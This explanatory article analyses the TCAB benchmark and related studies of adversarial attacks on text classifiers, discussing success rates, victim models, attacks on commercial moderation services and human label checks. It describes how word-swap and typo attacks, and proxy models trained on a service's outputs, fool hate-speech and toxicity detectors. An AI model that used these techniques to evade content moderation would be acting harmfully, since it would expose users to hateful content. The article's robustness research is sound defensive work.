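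All three are transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and they were close to the state of the art in text classification when work on TCAB began in 2020. Asthana and colleagues used several architectures to get a wider range of adversarial examples, because they built TCAB mainly to train software that recognizes attacks, not to find out which network is the most robust.

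### Accurate but easier to fool

The table gives the accuracy of the eighteen victims on clean text.

| Dataset | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Change | 79.8% | 81.2% | 80.1% |
| IMDB | 87.0% | 90.7% | 90.1% |
| SST-2 | 91.8% | 92.7% | 92.3% |
| Wikipedia | 96.5% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Hatebase | 95.8% | 95.8% | 93.9% |
| Civil Comments | 95.2% | 95.1% | 95.0% |

RoBERTa comes first or ties for first on every dataset except Civil Comments, where BERT leads by a tenth of a point. The figures for Wikipedia and Civil Comments are high in large part because toxic comments are rare. A more informative measure is how often a victim model gives a random toxic comment a higher toxicity score than a random non-toxic one. On Civil Comments, the three victim models do this 96.5% to 96.8% of the time.

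RoBERTa was usually the most accurate model but also the easiest to fool. Attacks succeeded against it 66% of the time, compared with 63% for BERT and 61% for XLNet. Its lead in accuracy is too small to make up for this. If these overall success rates applied to SST-2, accuracy under attack would be about 31.5% for RoBERTa and 36% for XLNet.

The rates pool attempts across all datasets. The published success counts and percentages imply that about two thirds of the attempts were on Climate Change and SST-2, so the ranking mostly reflects how the three networks handle tweets and short movie reviews. Asthana and colleagues don't break the rates down by victim and dataset, and they give no error bars. Each network's rate is based on hundreds of thousands of attempts, so the number of attempts is not the main source of uncertainty. Retraining the same network from a different random starting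 point might change its rate, but there is only one classifier per network and dataset, so the size of any change is unknown.

The training settings also differ. On IMDB, for example, RoBERTa was trained for ten epochs at a low learning rate, while BERT and XLNet were trained for five epochs at a rate 40 times as high. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of architecture and training.

RoBERTa's higher rate may also include more false successes. Crowdworkers found that 65.4% of the attacked texts that fooled RoBERTa kept their original label, compared with 68.9% for BERT and 68.6% for XLNet. Multiplying each victim's success rate by its share of preserved labels gives about 42% for XLNet and 43% for the other two, so most of the five-point gap disappears. This correction is rough because the crowdworkers rated similar numbers of texts from most datasets, whereas two datasets dominate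 the success rates. But it fits Yoo and Qi's suspicion that better classifiers are penalized for changing their predictions when the sentiment really has changed.

### Victims that read only part of the text

TCAB's IMDB victim models take only the first 128 tokens as input, about half of an average review. Asthana and colleagues don't discuss how this truncation affects the results, so the effects described here are inferences.

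The victim models probably lose some accuracy, since many reviewers state their verdict at the end. TCAB's BERT classified 87.0% of the reviews correctly, compared with 90.9% on the same dataset for the BERT that Jin and colleagues attacked with TextFooler.

The cutoff may also loosen some of the limits on edits. Suppose an attack may change a fifth of the words in a review and calculates that limit from the full review, as the genetic attacks probably do. In a 231-word review, it may change 46 words. If all 46 are in the part that the victim model receives, which is somewhat over 100 words, the attack changes around 40% of the model's input. A similarity check on the full review would also be easier to pass, because the half that is cut off stays identical.

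On Civil Comments, XLNet's input is cut off at 128 tokens and the other two networks' at 250. This could slightly favor XLNet, because attacks waste queries on text past the cutoff. The average comment has only 51 words, so the difference affects only the longer ones. Civil Comments also accounts for only about 15% of all attempts, so this can't explain much of the lower success rate of attacks on XLNet.

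### A different test for each victim

TCAB attacks only texts that the victim classifies correctly. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) follows the same rule and explains that if a classifier already gets a text wrong, an error after the attack could come from a lack of ability rather than a lack of robustness.

As a side effect of the rule, each victim is attacked on a slightly different set of texts. Suppose two victims classify the same 850 texts correctly, and an attack flips 60% of these for both. The better classifier gets 80 more texts right, and the weaker one gets 20 more. These extra texts are mostly borderline cases, and the attack flips 90% of them.

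| | Better classifier | Weaker classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Texts attacked | 930 | 870 |
| Texts flipped | 510 + 72 = 582 | 510 + 18 = 528 |
| Attack success rate | 62.6% | 60.7% |

The more accurate classifier looks less robust because its test also includes the additional difficult texts it classified correctly. The two classifiers did equally well on every text they were both tested on.

In TCAB, this can account for only a small part of the gap between RoBERTa and XLNet. On Climate Change, RoBERTa's accuracy is 1.1 points higher than XLNet's. Attacks on XLNet succeed 61% of the time, and adding 1.1 points' worth of texts that all flip would raise that rate to only about 61.5%. The effect could be larger between BERT and RoBERTa on IMDB, where their accuracy differs by 3.7 points. Comparing victims only on texts that all of them classify correctly would remove the problem but leave out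 many of the hardest texts.

### Do rankings carry over?

Other experiments have ranked BERT and RoBERTa differently. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) attacked three victim models: a BiLSTM (an LSTM that reads text in both directions), BERT, and a RoBERTa model already trained on adversarial examples. The tasks included spotting propaganda in news articles and rumors on Twitter.

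BeamAttack uses beam search to delete words or replace them with suggestions from a masked language model. It usually keeps searching until it has ten successful versions of a text, then picks the one closest in meaning to the original. The table compares its success rates with those of two older attacks.

| Task | Attack | BiLSTM | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | DeepWordBug | 38% | 36% | 17% |
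| Propaganda | BERT-Attack | 80% | 70% | 32% |
| Propaganda | BeamAttack | 97% | 98% | 97% |
| Rumors | DeepWordBug | 24% | 23% | 18% |
| Rumors | BERT-Attack | 79% | 44% | 41% |
| Rumors | BeamAttack | 100% | 80% | 87% |

With the two older attacks, the BiLSTM is the easiest to fool and RoBERTa the hardest on both tasks. BeamAttack fools all three models almost every time on propaganda, and on rumors it succeeds more often against RoBERTa than against BERT. How the models rank can therefore depend on how strong the attack is.

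When success rates are all close to 100%, victim models can still differ in how many queries an attack needs. With the same search settings, BeamAttack needed an average of 1,373 queries per text to attack BERT on propaganda detection and 10,287 to attack RoBERTa. RoBERTa's extra training is a likely reason, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of architecture.

Fazla and colleagues also report that the order of vulnerability reverses for attacks that change more words. Among successful attacks that changed one to three words, most were against the BiLSTM, followed by BERT and then RoBERTa. Among those that changed four or more, RoBERTa came first. They interpret this as a result of RoBERTa being harder to fool, so that more of the successful attacks on it need many edits. The reversal doesn't mean that RoBERTa becomes the weakest victim once an attacker may change more words.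 For example, if an attack fools each victim on 100 texts, and 90 of the successes against the BiLSTM but only 70 of those against RoBERTa need at most three edits, RoBERTa leads the longer category by 30 to 10.

BeamAttack has high success rates, but in a separate human evaluation only 7% of its texts kept their original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. In one text, the statement that the band Rage Against the Machine "stopped being together" became "stopped being pants". All of the rated texts came from a fact-checking task, and 96% of them were attacks on RoBERTa, so attacks on other victims might have produced better texts.

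### What the victim learned before

The same network can be more or less robust depending on what it learned before its final training. Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, using ten pretrained models and three datasets on hate speech, political bias and gender bias. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on only 600 texts from the target dataset, and another on 12,000 texts from a different dataset and then on the same 600. They attacked both copies with TextFooler and A2T on a test set of 1,000 texts.

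For hate speech, the average success rates of six of the ten models were as follows.

| Model | Target dataset only | Another dataset first |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 49.0% | 51.5% |
| RoBERTa | 43.1% | 46.9% |
| RoBERTa-large | 36.0% | 40.3% |
| GPT-2 | 46.3% | 47.2% |
| Phi-2 | 39.6% | 43.2% |
| Gemma 2B | 42.6% | 49.9% |

The rate rose for all ten models on hate speech, and in 25 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset. Many of the increases are too small to mean much on their own, since a rate based on roughly 800 attacked texts has a margin of error of about three points. The stronger evidence is that nearly all the changes were increases. The main exceptions were the two most recent models, Phi-2 and Gemma 2B, whose rates fell by about eight and nine points on political bias. Turbal and colleagues trained these two with LoRA, which leaves the original network unchanged and trains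 a small set of added parameters.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of a different dataset from that of more training, because the second copy of each model was trained on 21 times as many texts. Both differences are common in practice, though, since developers often start from a classifier that someone else has already fine-tuned.

Earlier training can also change a ranking. Gemma 2B was slightly harder to fool than RoBERTa when both had trained only on hate speech, but three points easier after training on another dataset first. RoBERTa was harder to fool than BERT on hate speech, the opposite of TCAB's overall result, but easier to fool on gender bias without the earlier training. TCAB's order of XLNet, BERT and RoBERTa may therefore not hold beyond those eighteen classifiers.

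### Larger models and language models as classifiers

TCAB's victim models are small by current standards. BERT has about 110 million parameters (the numbers that a network adjusts during training), while recent language models have billions. Howe and colleagues tested whether size makes a difference, using language models from two families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). To turn each model into a classifier, they replaced the part that predicts the next word with one that predicts a label, then fine-tuned the model on 20,000 examples.

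The main attack, GCG, uses gradients to find ten tokens to append to the text. On IMDB reviews, it succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam emails, though, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. In a task that asked which of two words was longer, size made no difference. For Qwen2.5 models, size helped somewhat on IMDB but not on spam.

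Larger models aren't always more robust, even though size helps a lot on one sentiment dataset. It is uncertain how far this applies to typos and synonyms, because GCG leaves the original words unchanged and adds a string of tokens after them. Turbal and colleagues used word replacement and also found no steady trend with size. On hate speech, without earlier fine-tuning, RoBERTa-large was seven points harder to fool than RoBERTa-base, but the two sizes of BERT were equally easy to fool.

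Some studies of language models are too small to support a ranking. In *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025) report that TextFooler succeeded against BERT on 93.75% of texts (45 of 48 attempts), and that no attack succeeded against RoBERTa or Flan-T5, which gives its answer as text. But BERT had classified only 48 of 100 movie-review texts correctly, which is slightly worse than guessing and suggests that it had never properly learned the task.

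RoBERTa's perfect score is based on only seven attacked texts. An attack that normally succeeds a third of the time would fail on all seven about 6% of the time. The average number of queries reported for Flan-T5 implies that its score also comes from seven texts. The tables list RoBERTa's clean accuracy as both 35% and 20%. The study doesn't show that either model is robust. In larger experiments, Guo and colleagues and Sultana and colleagues both fooled GPT-4o, a much more capable model.

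*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to label about 7,800 texts as hateful or not. The model agreed with human labels on 86.4% of them, roughly level with the best specialized detector on the same data. But the study used GPT-5-mini only as an annotator and did not attack it, so these results on clean text don't show how robust it is to adversarial attacks.

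### Commercial services as victims

The main aim of Becker and colleagues' September 2026 study was to reproduce HateBench, a 2025 benchmark by Shen and colleagues that tests hate speech detectors on text written by language models. HateBench also includes attacks on three detectors: Google's Perspective API, OpenAI's moderation service and the open classifier TweetHate.

Becker and colleagues reproduced most of the attack results when they reran DeepWordBug, TextBugger, PWWS, TextFooler and a paraphrasing attack on the same 120 texts. For Perspective and TweetHate, most success rates were within one percentage point of the originals, and the largest difference was 3.5 points. The ranking of the attacks also stayed almost the same, with word replacement the most effective.

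However, the original sample was too easy. It was supposed to contain only texts that all three detectors flagged as hateful. These detectors return a score, and the researcher chooses the threshold above which a text counts as hateful. For OpenAI's detector, the original study used a threshold of 0.055 to select texts but 0.37 to judge attacks, so six of the 120 texts counted as successful attacks before anyone had edited them.

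On a fresh sample of 120 texts, attack success rates against TweetHate and OpenAI's detector were 6.2 points lower on average. Becker and colleagues attribute this mostly to the borderline texts. The mismatched threshold applied only to OpenAI's detector, though, so chance differences between two small samples probably contributed too.

OpenAI had deprecated the moderation model used in the original study, so Becker and colleagues tested its successor. On the original texts, the attacks' success rates differed from those against the old model by about five points on average, and most were lower. The biggest improvement, 13 points, was against a version of TextFooler that is not allowed to change words naming the targeted group. The new model did slightly worse against ordinary TextFooler, but that attack often changes the name of the group. A text that no longer targets a protected group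 may no longer be hate speech, so the model can be right not to flag it.

The new model is still easy to fool. Even the least effective attack, DeepWordBug, succeeded on 71.1% of the original texts and 66.7% of the fresh ones. In a small manual check, Becker and colleagues judged that about 80% of its successful edits left the text as hateful as before.

An attacker can also make a proxy model by training it on a service's answers. The proxies that Becker and colleagues trained this way agreed with the real detectors on 92% to 95% of texts. Some benchmarks also use substitute models. AdvGLUE and TaeBench create their examples with proxies, and DecisionRobust tests its examples on held-out models.

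### The closure of Perspective API

Becker and colleagues could not tell whether Google had updated Perspective since the original experiments. This was a long-standing problem. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Google's Jigsaw group, which developed Perspective, retrained the model without giving researchers a complete record of changes or a way to request an older version. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit.

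The updates could change results substantially. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports a rescoring of RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 dataset for testing whether language models produce toxic text. By February 2023, the average toxicity score had fallen by 34%. About 10,000 prompts had moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 had moved the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by about half. Hartmann and colleagues report that rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a popular toxicity benchmark.

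In an attack experiment, an update like this is hard to distinguish from a successful edit. Suppose a comment scores 0.60 before an attack and 0.45 after it, with a threshold of 0.50. If the model changed between the two queries, the unedited comment might also score 0.45. Scoring the original and the edited text on the same day reduces this risk, but it doesn't make success rates from 2020 and 2023 comparable.

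Once Perspective closes at the end of 2026, nobody will be able to repeat attacks on it or check their published success rates. Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool, according to the notice on Perspective API's website.

Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same texts, but the scores can't replace Perspective as a victim because an attack needs scores for new, edited texts.

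Hartmann and colleagues warn that OpenAI's moderation service could cause the same problem, because the name that users normally call always points to the latest model. Becker and colleagues avoided this by requesting a version dated September 26, 2024, but that works only as long as OpenAI keeps it available. TCAB's victim models don't depend on a company in this way, because Asthana and colleagues published the code for training them. Other researchers can train and attack close equivalents, although a retrained classifier won't make exactly the same mistakes.

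## How TCAB pools twelve attacks on six datasets

Asthana and colleagues built TCAB to train software that determines whether someone edited a suspicious text to fool a classifier and, if so, which attack they used. TCAB is often cited for its success rates, which are a by-product of collecting examples for this task.

TCAB's website, *The Text Classification Attack Benchmark*, contrasts the dataset with benchmarks that measure robustness. Those benchmarks need people to check each example, which is expensive, so they stay small. AdvGLUE, for instance, has about 5,000 checked examples, while TCAB has 1.5 million, nearly all unchecked. Asthana and colleagues paid about $3,200 to have people rate 5,581 of TCAB's examples. At that price, rating all of them would have cost roughly $860,000.

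*Identifying Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Xie, Brophy and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the TCAB paper, explains what a defender could learn by recognizing an attack. If many accounts on a social network use the same attack, they may belong to a coordinated campaign. An unfamiliar attack suggests an attacker with more skill or resources. The approach assumes that most attackers use whatever is convenient, such as a public toolkit. That was reasonable in 2022, but today a language model may be just as convenient, and TCAB contains no texts that a language model rewrote in full.

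### From test text to stored example

The pipeline works as follows for each victim model and dataset:

1. Take the texts in the test set that the victim classifies correctly. For the toxicity datasets, keep only the toxic ones.
2. Run each of the twelve attacks on these texts, with at most 500 queries per text.
3. Store every edited text that flips the victim's label, and discard the failed attempts.
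4. Add a random sample of clean texts from the test set.
5. Divide the result into training, validation and test portions of 60%, 20% and 20%, keeping all versions of the same original text together.

Without the last rule, a detector might be trained on "the acting is amateirish" and tested on "the acting is aateurish". It could then answer correctly by memorizing the sentence, without learning anything about typos.

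Between November 2020 and November 2021, Asthana and colleagues ran twelve attacks against three victim models on each of six datasets, for a total of 216 combinations. They collected 1,504,607 successful attacks and 909,987 clean entries. The six test sets together contain far fewer texts than that, so some clean texts must repeat. Each entry records the output of one victim, so the same clean text probably appears up to three times.

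An entry for a successful attack contains the original and edited texts, the victim model's confidence scores for both, the number of queries and the share of words changed. Asthana and colleagues published the training and validation portions, about 1.93 million entries in all, and provide the test portion on request.

Xie and colleagues tried every attack in TextAttack and OpenAttack and kept those that consistently fooled the victim models without crashing. Eight of TextAttack's 16 attacks met this standard, as did four of the 13 they counted in OpenAttack. All twelve edit words or characters, so OpenAttack's sentence-rewriting attacks are missing. Selecting attacks that work consistently also raises the average success rate, so that rate doesn't represent published attacks in general.

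### The success rates

The table gives the share of attack attempts that succeeded, combined over the three victim models. It lists the attacks in order of their average success rate across the six datasets.

| Attack | Toolkit | Climate Change | IMDB | SST-2 | Wikipedia | Hatebase | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | TextAttack | 92% | 51% | 94% | 82% | 83% | 98% |
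| DeepWordBug | TextAttack | 86% | 74% | 79% | 79% | 76% | 99% |
| TextBugger | OpenAttack | 81% | 79% | 65% | 74% | 54% | 97% |
| VIPER | OpenAttack | 62% | 88% | 63% | 66% | 67% | 75% |
| TextBugger | TextAttack | 74% | 57% | 68% | 65% | 56% | 95% |
| BAE | TextAttack | 52% | 36% | 68% | 61% | 61% | 71% |
| PSO | TextAttack | 59% | 27% | 72% | 31% | 35% | 62% |
| Genetic | OpenAttack | 67% | 46% | 34% | 45% | 13% | 80% |
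| HotFlip | OpenAttack | 52% | 36% | 42% | 37% | 35% | 75% |
| Pruthi | TextAttack | 43% | 19% | 59% | 35% | 40% | 67% |
| IGA | TextAttack | 52% | 0% | 59% | 0% | 54% | 64% |
| FasterGenetic | TextAttack | 38% | 11% | 30% | 32% | 33% | 66% |

DeepWordBug's 99% on Civil Comments is the highest rate, but the dataset probably explains it more than the attack does. TextFooler and both versions of TextBugger reach at least 95% there, and the weakest attack reaches 62%. Many of the dataset's toxic comments seem to be borderline or to depend on one or two words, and they are short enough on average to leave most of the query budget for testing typos.

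The budget is much tighter for long texts. An attack that ranks words by deleting them one at a time can't finish ranking a text of 500 words or more. Consistent with this, DeepWordBug succeeded on most texts under 500 words, but it failed on texts of more than 1,000 words, as did TextFooler, TextBugger and BAE.

FasterGenetic's 11% on IMDB is the lowest rate apart from IGA's zeros, probably mainly because of the query budget. Its search code in TextAttack, which reimplements the method from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, starts from 60 edited versions of the text. For each version, TextAttack queries the victim model with every permitted substitute for one word. With eight substitutes per word, this takes up to 480 queries and leaves almost none for combining edits.

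### IGA's two zeros

IGA has no successes on IMDB or Wikipedia. Asthana and colleagues give no reason, although they mention that the attack did especially badly on very long texts.

IGA's starting procedure certainly takes many queries. In the TextAttack code, IGA replaces each word in turn with its most damaging substitute, then keeps the first 60 versions. It tries up to 50 substitutes per word, subject to a limit on the distance between word vectors. If 115 words of an average IMDB review are open to change and each has five permitted substitutes, this step alone would take 575 queries.

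But a shortage of queries should lower the success rate gradually, not to exactly zero. Wikipedia comments average 68 words, only 17 more than Civil Comments, where IGA succeeded 64% of the time. Some texts also need only one edit. The Pruthi attack, which changes a single word by default in TextAttack, succeeded on 19% of IMDB reviews and 35% of Wikipedia comments. IGA tests single-word changes from its first query, so it should have fooled at least a few of the victim models.

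A more likely explanation is that IGA never ran properly on these two datasets, which would make the zeros missing results rather than failed attacks. Including them lowers IGA's mean success rate from 57% to 38%.

### One attack, two toolkits

OpenAttack's version of TextBugger succeeded on 79% of IMDB reviews, compared with 57% for TextAttack's. OpenAttack's version can use gradients to rank words, so it doesn't need to query the victim model once for each word. TextAttack's version ranks them with queries, which takes almost half the query budget on an average review.

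The difference disappears on short texts. TextAttack's version is slightly ahead on SST-2 (68% to 65%) and Hatebase (56% to 54%), where texts average 19 and 14 words and ranking the words takes few queries. This pattern supports the query budget as one explanation. Another possible explanation is a looser limit on edits, which would also raise the success rate. The OpenAttack attacks in TCAB all change more of the text, on average, than any of the TextAttack ones. The two versions of TextBugger also attacked different numbers of IMDB reviews, roughly 42,000 and 14,000 counting each review once per victim model, so their success rates don't come from the same sample.

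Genetic and FasterGenetic, which use closely related methods, show a similar split. OpenAttack's Genetic succeeded four times as often on IMDB, while TextAttack's FasterGenetic succeeded more than twice as often on Hatebase. Neither the budget nor looser limits would obviously produce both results. The published rates don't show how much of the difference comes from the method and how much from the software.

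Default settings also make some toolkit attacks weaker than the originals. TextAttack implements only the version of BAE that replaces words, but the BAE paper had more success when it also allowed insertions. The Pruthi attack changes only one word by default, which matches the weaker of the two attacks that Pruthi and colleagues tested on sentiment. A low rate in the table may therefore reflect a setting that an attacker could change.

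### The access labels

TCAB labels each attack white box, gray box or black box according to how much of the victim classifier the attacker can see. Researchers can use these labels to train software that predicts an attacker's level of access from an edited text. But the labels don't match the information the attacks use.

| What the attack uses | Attacks | TCAB's label |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | HotFlip, TextBugger (OpenAttack) | White box |
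| Confidence scores | DeepWordBug, FasterGenetic, Genetic, IGA, Pruthi | Gray box |
| Confidence scores | BAE, PSO, TextBugger (TextAttack), TextFooler | Black box |
| Nothing from the victim during the search | VIPER | Black box |

TextFooler and DeepWordBug, for example, have different labels but need the same access, because TextAttack runs both with the same greedy search based on confidence scores.

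The team's papers differ on this. In *What Models Know About Their Attackers*, Xie, Brophy and colleagues (2021) label both attacks black box, but they also say they treat attacks that need confidence scores as white box, which would make both attacks white box.

A program trained on TCAB's labels to distinguish gray-box from black-box attacks would therefore largely learn to distinguish five particular attacks from five others. None of the twelve attacks uses only the victim model's final label, so TCAB also has no examples from an attacker who can see whether a comment stays up but not its score.

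### How pooling weights the attacks

The success table also gives the number of successes for each attack and dataset. Dividing it by the success rate gives the approximate number of attempts:

attempts ≈ successes / success rate

Within each of the three toxicity datasets, every attack has about the same number of attempts, which is about 7,400 on Wikipedia (leaving out IGA), 6,000 on Hatebase and 30,000 on Civil Comments. On the sentiment datasets, the number varies widely between attacks. The table shows six of the twelve attacks on SST-2.

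| Attack on SST-2 | Success rate | Successes | Approximate attempts | Share of SST-2 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 79% | 74,100 | 94,000 | 16% |
| PSO | 72% | 66,700 | 93,000 | 15% |
| Genetic | 34% | 29,500 | 87,000 | 6% |
| TextFooler | 94% | 5,500 | 6,000 | 1% |
| BAE | 68% | 4,000 | 6,000 | 1% |
| FasterGenetic | 30% | 1,800 | 6,000 | 0.4% |

TextFooler is the strongest attack on SST-2, but it supplies only about 1% of the examples. Genetic succeeds about a third as often but supplies five times as many examples. An attack's share of the pool therefore depends mostly on how often Asthana and colleagues ran it.

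TCAB doesn't explain why some attacks had so many fewer attempts than others. TextAttack's TextBugger also had only about 6,000 on SST-2. Like the three attacks at the bottom of the table, it uses a second neural network to check its edits, which takes time. But TextFooler also uses one and had about 94,000 attempts on the climate tweets, so running time can't be the only reason.

The datasets also contribute unequally to the pool. Civil Comments contains 83% of the texts in the six source datasets but supplies only about 19% of the successful attacks, because TCAB attacks only the toxic comments in a tenth of it. The other two toxicity datasets, Wikipedia and Hatebase, supply about 3% and 2%. The three sentiment datasets supply about three quarters of the attacks (Climate Change about 37%, SST-2 30% and IMDB 10%), although Asthana and colleagues consider toxicity detection the more likely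 target for real attackers.

These shares are approximate because the rounded counts in the table add up to about 1.54 million, more than the official total of 1,504,607. Xie and colleagues published the same table in January 2022 with a total of 1,539,881, so the later paper probably reused it after the team had removed some examples from the dataset.

Climate Change's weight in TCAB is also hard to reconcile with the described method. Asthana and colleagues say they held out a tenth of the dataset, about 6,200 tweets, for testing. With three victims, that allows at most 18,700 attempts per attack, but DeepWordBug alone has 80,900 successes. The team must have attacked many more tweets than the test set contained, or attacked the same ones repeatedly. If the extra tweets came from the training data, the success rates would be partly based on texts the victims had been trained on.

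### Why successes alone don't measure robustness

Every adversarial example in TCAB fooled the victim model it was made for. Rerunning that model on those examples therefore gives an accuracy of 0%, whether the attack originally succeeded on 99% of texts or 11%. Calculating a robustness score also requires the failed attacks, which TCAB's files don't contain.

The published success rates fill part of this gap, but only for the eighteen original victim models. They give the share of texts that withstood each attack but don't identify those texts. The files don't reliably identify them either, because a clean text with no adversarial version may have withstood every attack or may never have been attacked. The query counts also cover only successful attacks. Failed attempts often use up the whole query budget, so the average count probably understates how many queries an attack uses.

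Testing a new classifier on TCAB's examples is a transfer attack. Suppose the new classifier correctly calls "the acting is aateurish" negative. It may be robust to typos, or it may have different weak points from the original victim and fail on "amateurich". DeepWordBug would search for such a weak point if it could query the new classifier, but TCAB's stored examples are fixed. The test therefore tends to favor the new classifier over the original victims, which score zero by design.

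The pool's weights affect this kind of test too. Suppose a new classifier gets 80% of TextFooler's SST-2 examples wrong and 20% of every other attack's. Its error rate is 25% if all twelve attacks count equally, but about 21% if every example counts equally, because TextFooler has so few examples. If the classifier instead gets 80% wrong on DeepWordBug and 20% on every other attack, weighting attacks equally still gives 25%, but weighting examples equally gives 30%.

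Accuracy on the complete files is even less informative. About 38% of the entries are clean texts, and that share depends on how many texts the team sampled, not on how often attacks happen.

### Three ways to combine attacks

Even when the failures are available, there are several ways to combine the results of many attacks into one number. For example, two attacks might target the same classifier. Attack A runs on 100 texts and flips 80, and attack B runs on ten of those texts and flips four.

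- The average of the two success rates is (80% + 40%) / 2 = 60%.
- Weighting by the number of attempts gives 84 / 110 = 76%.
- Counting a text as broken if any attack flips it gives at least 80%, and up to 84% if B's four successes are all on texts that A failed to flip.

An average over attacks describes an attacker who picks one at random. Weighting each attack by its number of attempts mostly reflects how the researchers divided their computing time. Counting a text as broken if any attack succeeds describes an attacker who can keep trying until one works, which is the more realistic threat when anyone can download a toolkit.

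The weighting can greatly change how attacks compare. Averaged over the six datasets, OpenAttack's version of TextBugger succeeds 75% of the time and TextAttack's 69%. Weighted by attempts, both succeed 76% to 77% of the time. TextAttack's version made about 42% of its attempts on Civil Comments, where almost every attack works, and this offsets its weaker results on the other datasets.

The comparison of the victim models may have changed for the same reason. In January 2022, Xie and colleagues reported that attacks succeeded 57% of the time against XLNet and 60% against both BERT and RoBERTa. The later paper has the same table of success rates but gives 61% for XLNet, 63% for BERT and 66% for RoBERTa. A plain average of the table's 72 rates is 58%, close to the earlier figures, while dividing all successes by all estimated attempts gives 63%, close to the later ones. The team probably switched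 from averaging the rates to pooling the attempts. If so, RoBERTa came out three points worse than BERT only because the attempts on climate tweets and short movie reviews counted for more.

Asthana and colleagues do not publish the share of texts that at least one attack flips. For the toxicity datasets, where the attacks appear to have run on the same texts, that share can't be lower than the strongest attack's success rate, which is in the success table.

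| Dataset | Average success rate | Strongest attack | Texts that withstand every attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 55% (without IGA) | TextFooler, 82% | At most 18% |
| Hatebase | 51% | TextFooler, 83% | At most 17% |
| Civil Comments | 79% | DeepWordBug, 99% | At most 1% |

On Hatebase, the average attack fails against a victim model about half of the time, but no more than one toxic tweet in six withstands all twelve attacks. The true share is probably lower, because other attacks will have flipped some of the tweets that TextFooler did not.

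Asthana and colleagues count how many of the twelve attacks succeeded on each text. On Civil Comments it was "not uncommon" for all twelve to succeed, while on IMDB more than three rarely did. The IMDB result makes reviews look safer than they are, because many attacks were never tried on many of the reviews. VIPER had about 44,000 attempts on IMDB and BAE about 14,000, so BAE never attacked at least two thirds of the reviews that VIPER did. The success rates on IMDB add up to 5.2, so if every attack had run on every review, about five would have succeeded on an average review.

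Any-attack counting has its own weakness, because a single edit that changes a text's meaning can be enough to count the text as broken. At least eight attacks flipped XLNet's label on a review whose author was "nevertheless dissatisfied with the movie as a whole". Pruthi only misspelled "nevertheless", so XLNet's new label, positive, was a real mistake. BAE changed "dissatisfied" to "satisfied", which makes positive a reasonable label. Pooling counts at least eight successes here, while any-attack counting counts one broken text. If only BAE's edit had flipped the label, the review would still count as broken, even though XLNet had classified the edited sentence correctly.

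## Whether attacked texts keep their true label

Only readers can tell how many of TCAB's successful attacks changed a text's true label, as BAE did when it turned "dissatisfied" into "satisfied". Researchers have asked readers three different questions, whose answers are easy to confuse:

- Does the text still deserve its original label?
- Does it still mean the same thing?
- Does it look as if nobody has altered it?

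The table shows how three real edits to movie reviews fare. BAE made the first two and TextFooler the third.

| Edit | Same label | Same meaning | Looks unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rotten pulp and living worms" → "fresh pulp and living worms" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "it never manages to" → "it still manages to" | No | No | Yes |
| "some clever bits" → "some clever smithereens" | Yes | Roughly | No |

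The first review compares watching a film to biting into a plum and getting a mouthful of worms. The attacked version, which calls the pulp fresh, is still a complaint, so RoBERTa was wrong to label it positive. In the second review, BAE turned a criticism into praise, so its true label changed.

The word "imperceptible" adds to the confusion. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that some attacks aim for text that looks like the original, while others aim for text with the same meaning. Neither goal is quite the same as keeping the text's true label.

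### TCAB's human study

Asthana and colleagues tested whether attacked texts keep their true label by asking people to rate them. They drew 30 successful attacks at random for each combination of attack, victim model and dataset, or 15 for the long IMDB reviews. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, saw only the edited text and rated it from 1 to 5, where 5 meant strongly positive or strongly toxic. Five workers rated each of 5,581 texts. Toxic comments and positive reviews counted as keeping their label if the median rating was above 3, and negative reviews did if it was below 3.

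By this rule, 67.6% of the texts kept their label. The table gives the rate for each dataset, along with the dataset's approximate share of the rated texts and of all attacks in TCAB.

| Dataset | Kept their label | Share of rated texts | Share of TCAB's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Change | 48.3% | 19% | 37% |
| SST-2 | 50.7% | 19% | 30% |
| IMDB | 52.4% | 9% | 10% |
| Wikipedia | 81.2% | 17% | 3% |
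| Hatebase | 80.7% | 19% | 2% |
| Civil Comments | 81.3% | 19% | 19% |

The overall figure of 67.6% describes the rated sample, not TCAB as a whole. Toxic comments make up more than half of the sample but only about a quarter of the benchmark, and they keep their labels far more often. Weighting each dataset's rate by its share of TCAB's attacks gives about 57%. Weighting by attack as well gives about 60%, because the study's breakdown by attack has slightly higher figures for two of the sentiment datasets. Asthana and colleagues don't publish either estimate, but both can be calculated from their counts. At 57%, about 640,000 of the 1.5 million stored attacks would no longer match their original label.

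Asthana and colleagues acknowledge that many of their attacks are "arguably not entirely successful". They write that a version of their dataset with only human-verified attacks would be useful but much more expensive. AdvGLUE and TaeBench use people to filter their examples, and DecisionRobust also checks labels.

### A missing control

The study reports no ratings of unedited texts, so it can't show how many would have failed the same test, though some certainly would have. For example, if five workers rate a mildly negative review 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4, the median is 3 and the review counts as changed, even if they would have rated it the same before the attack.

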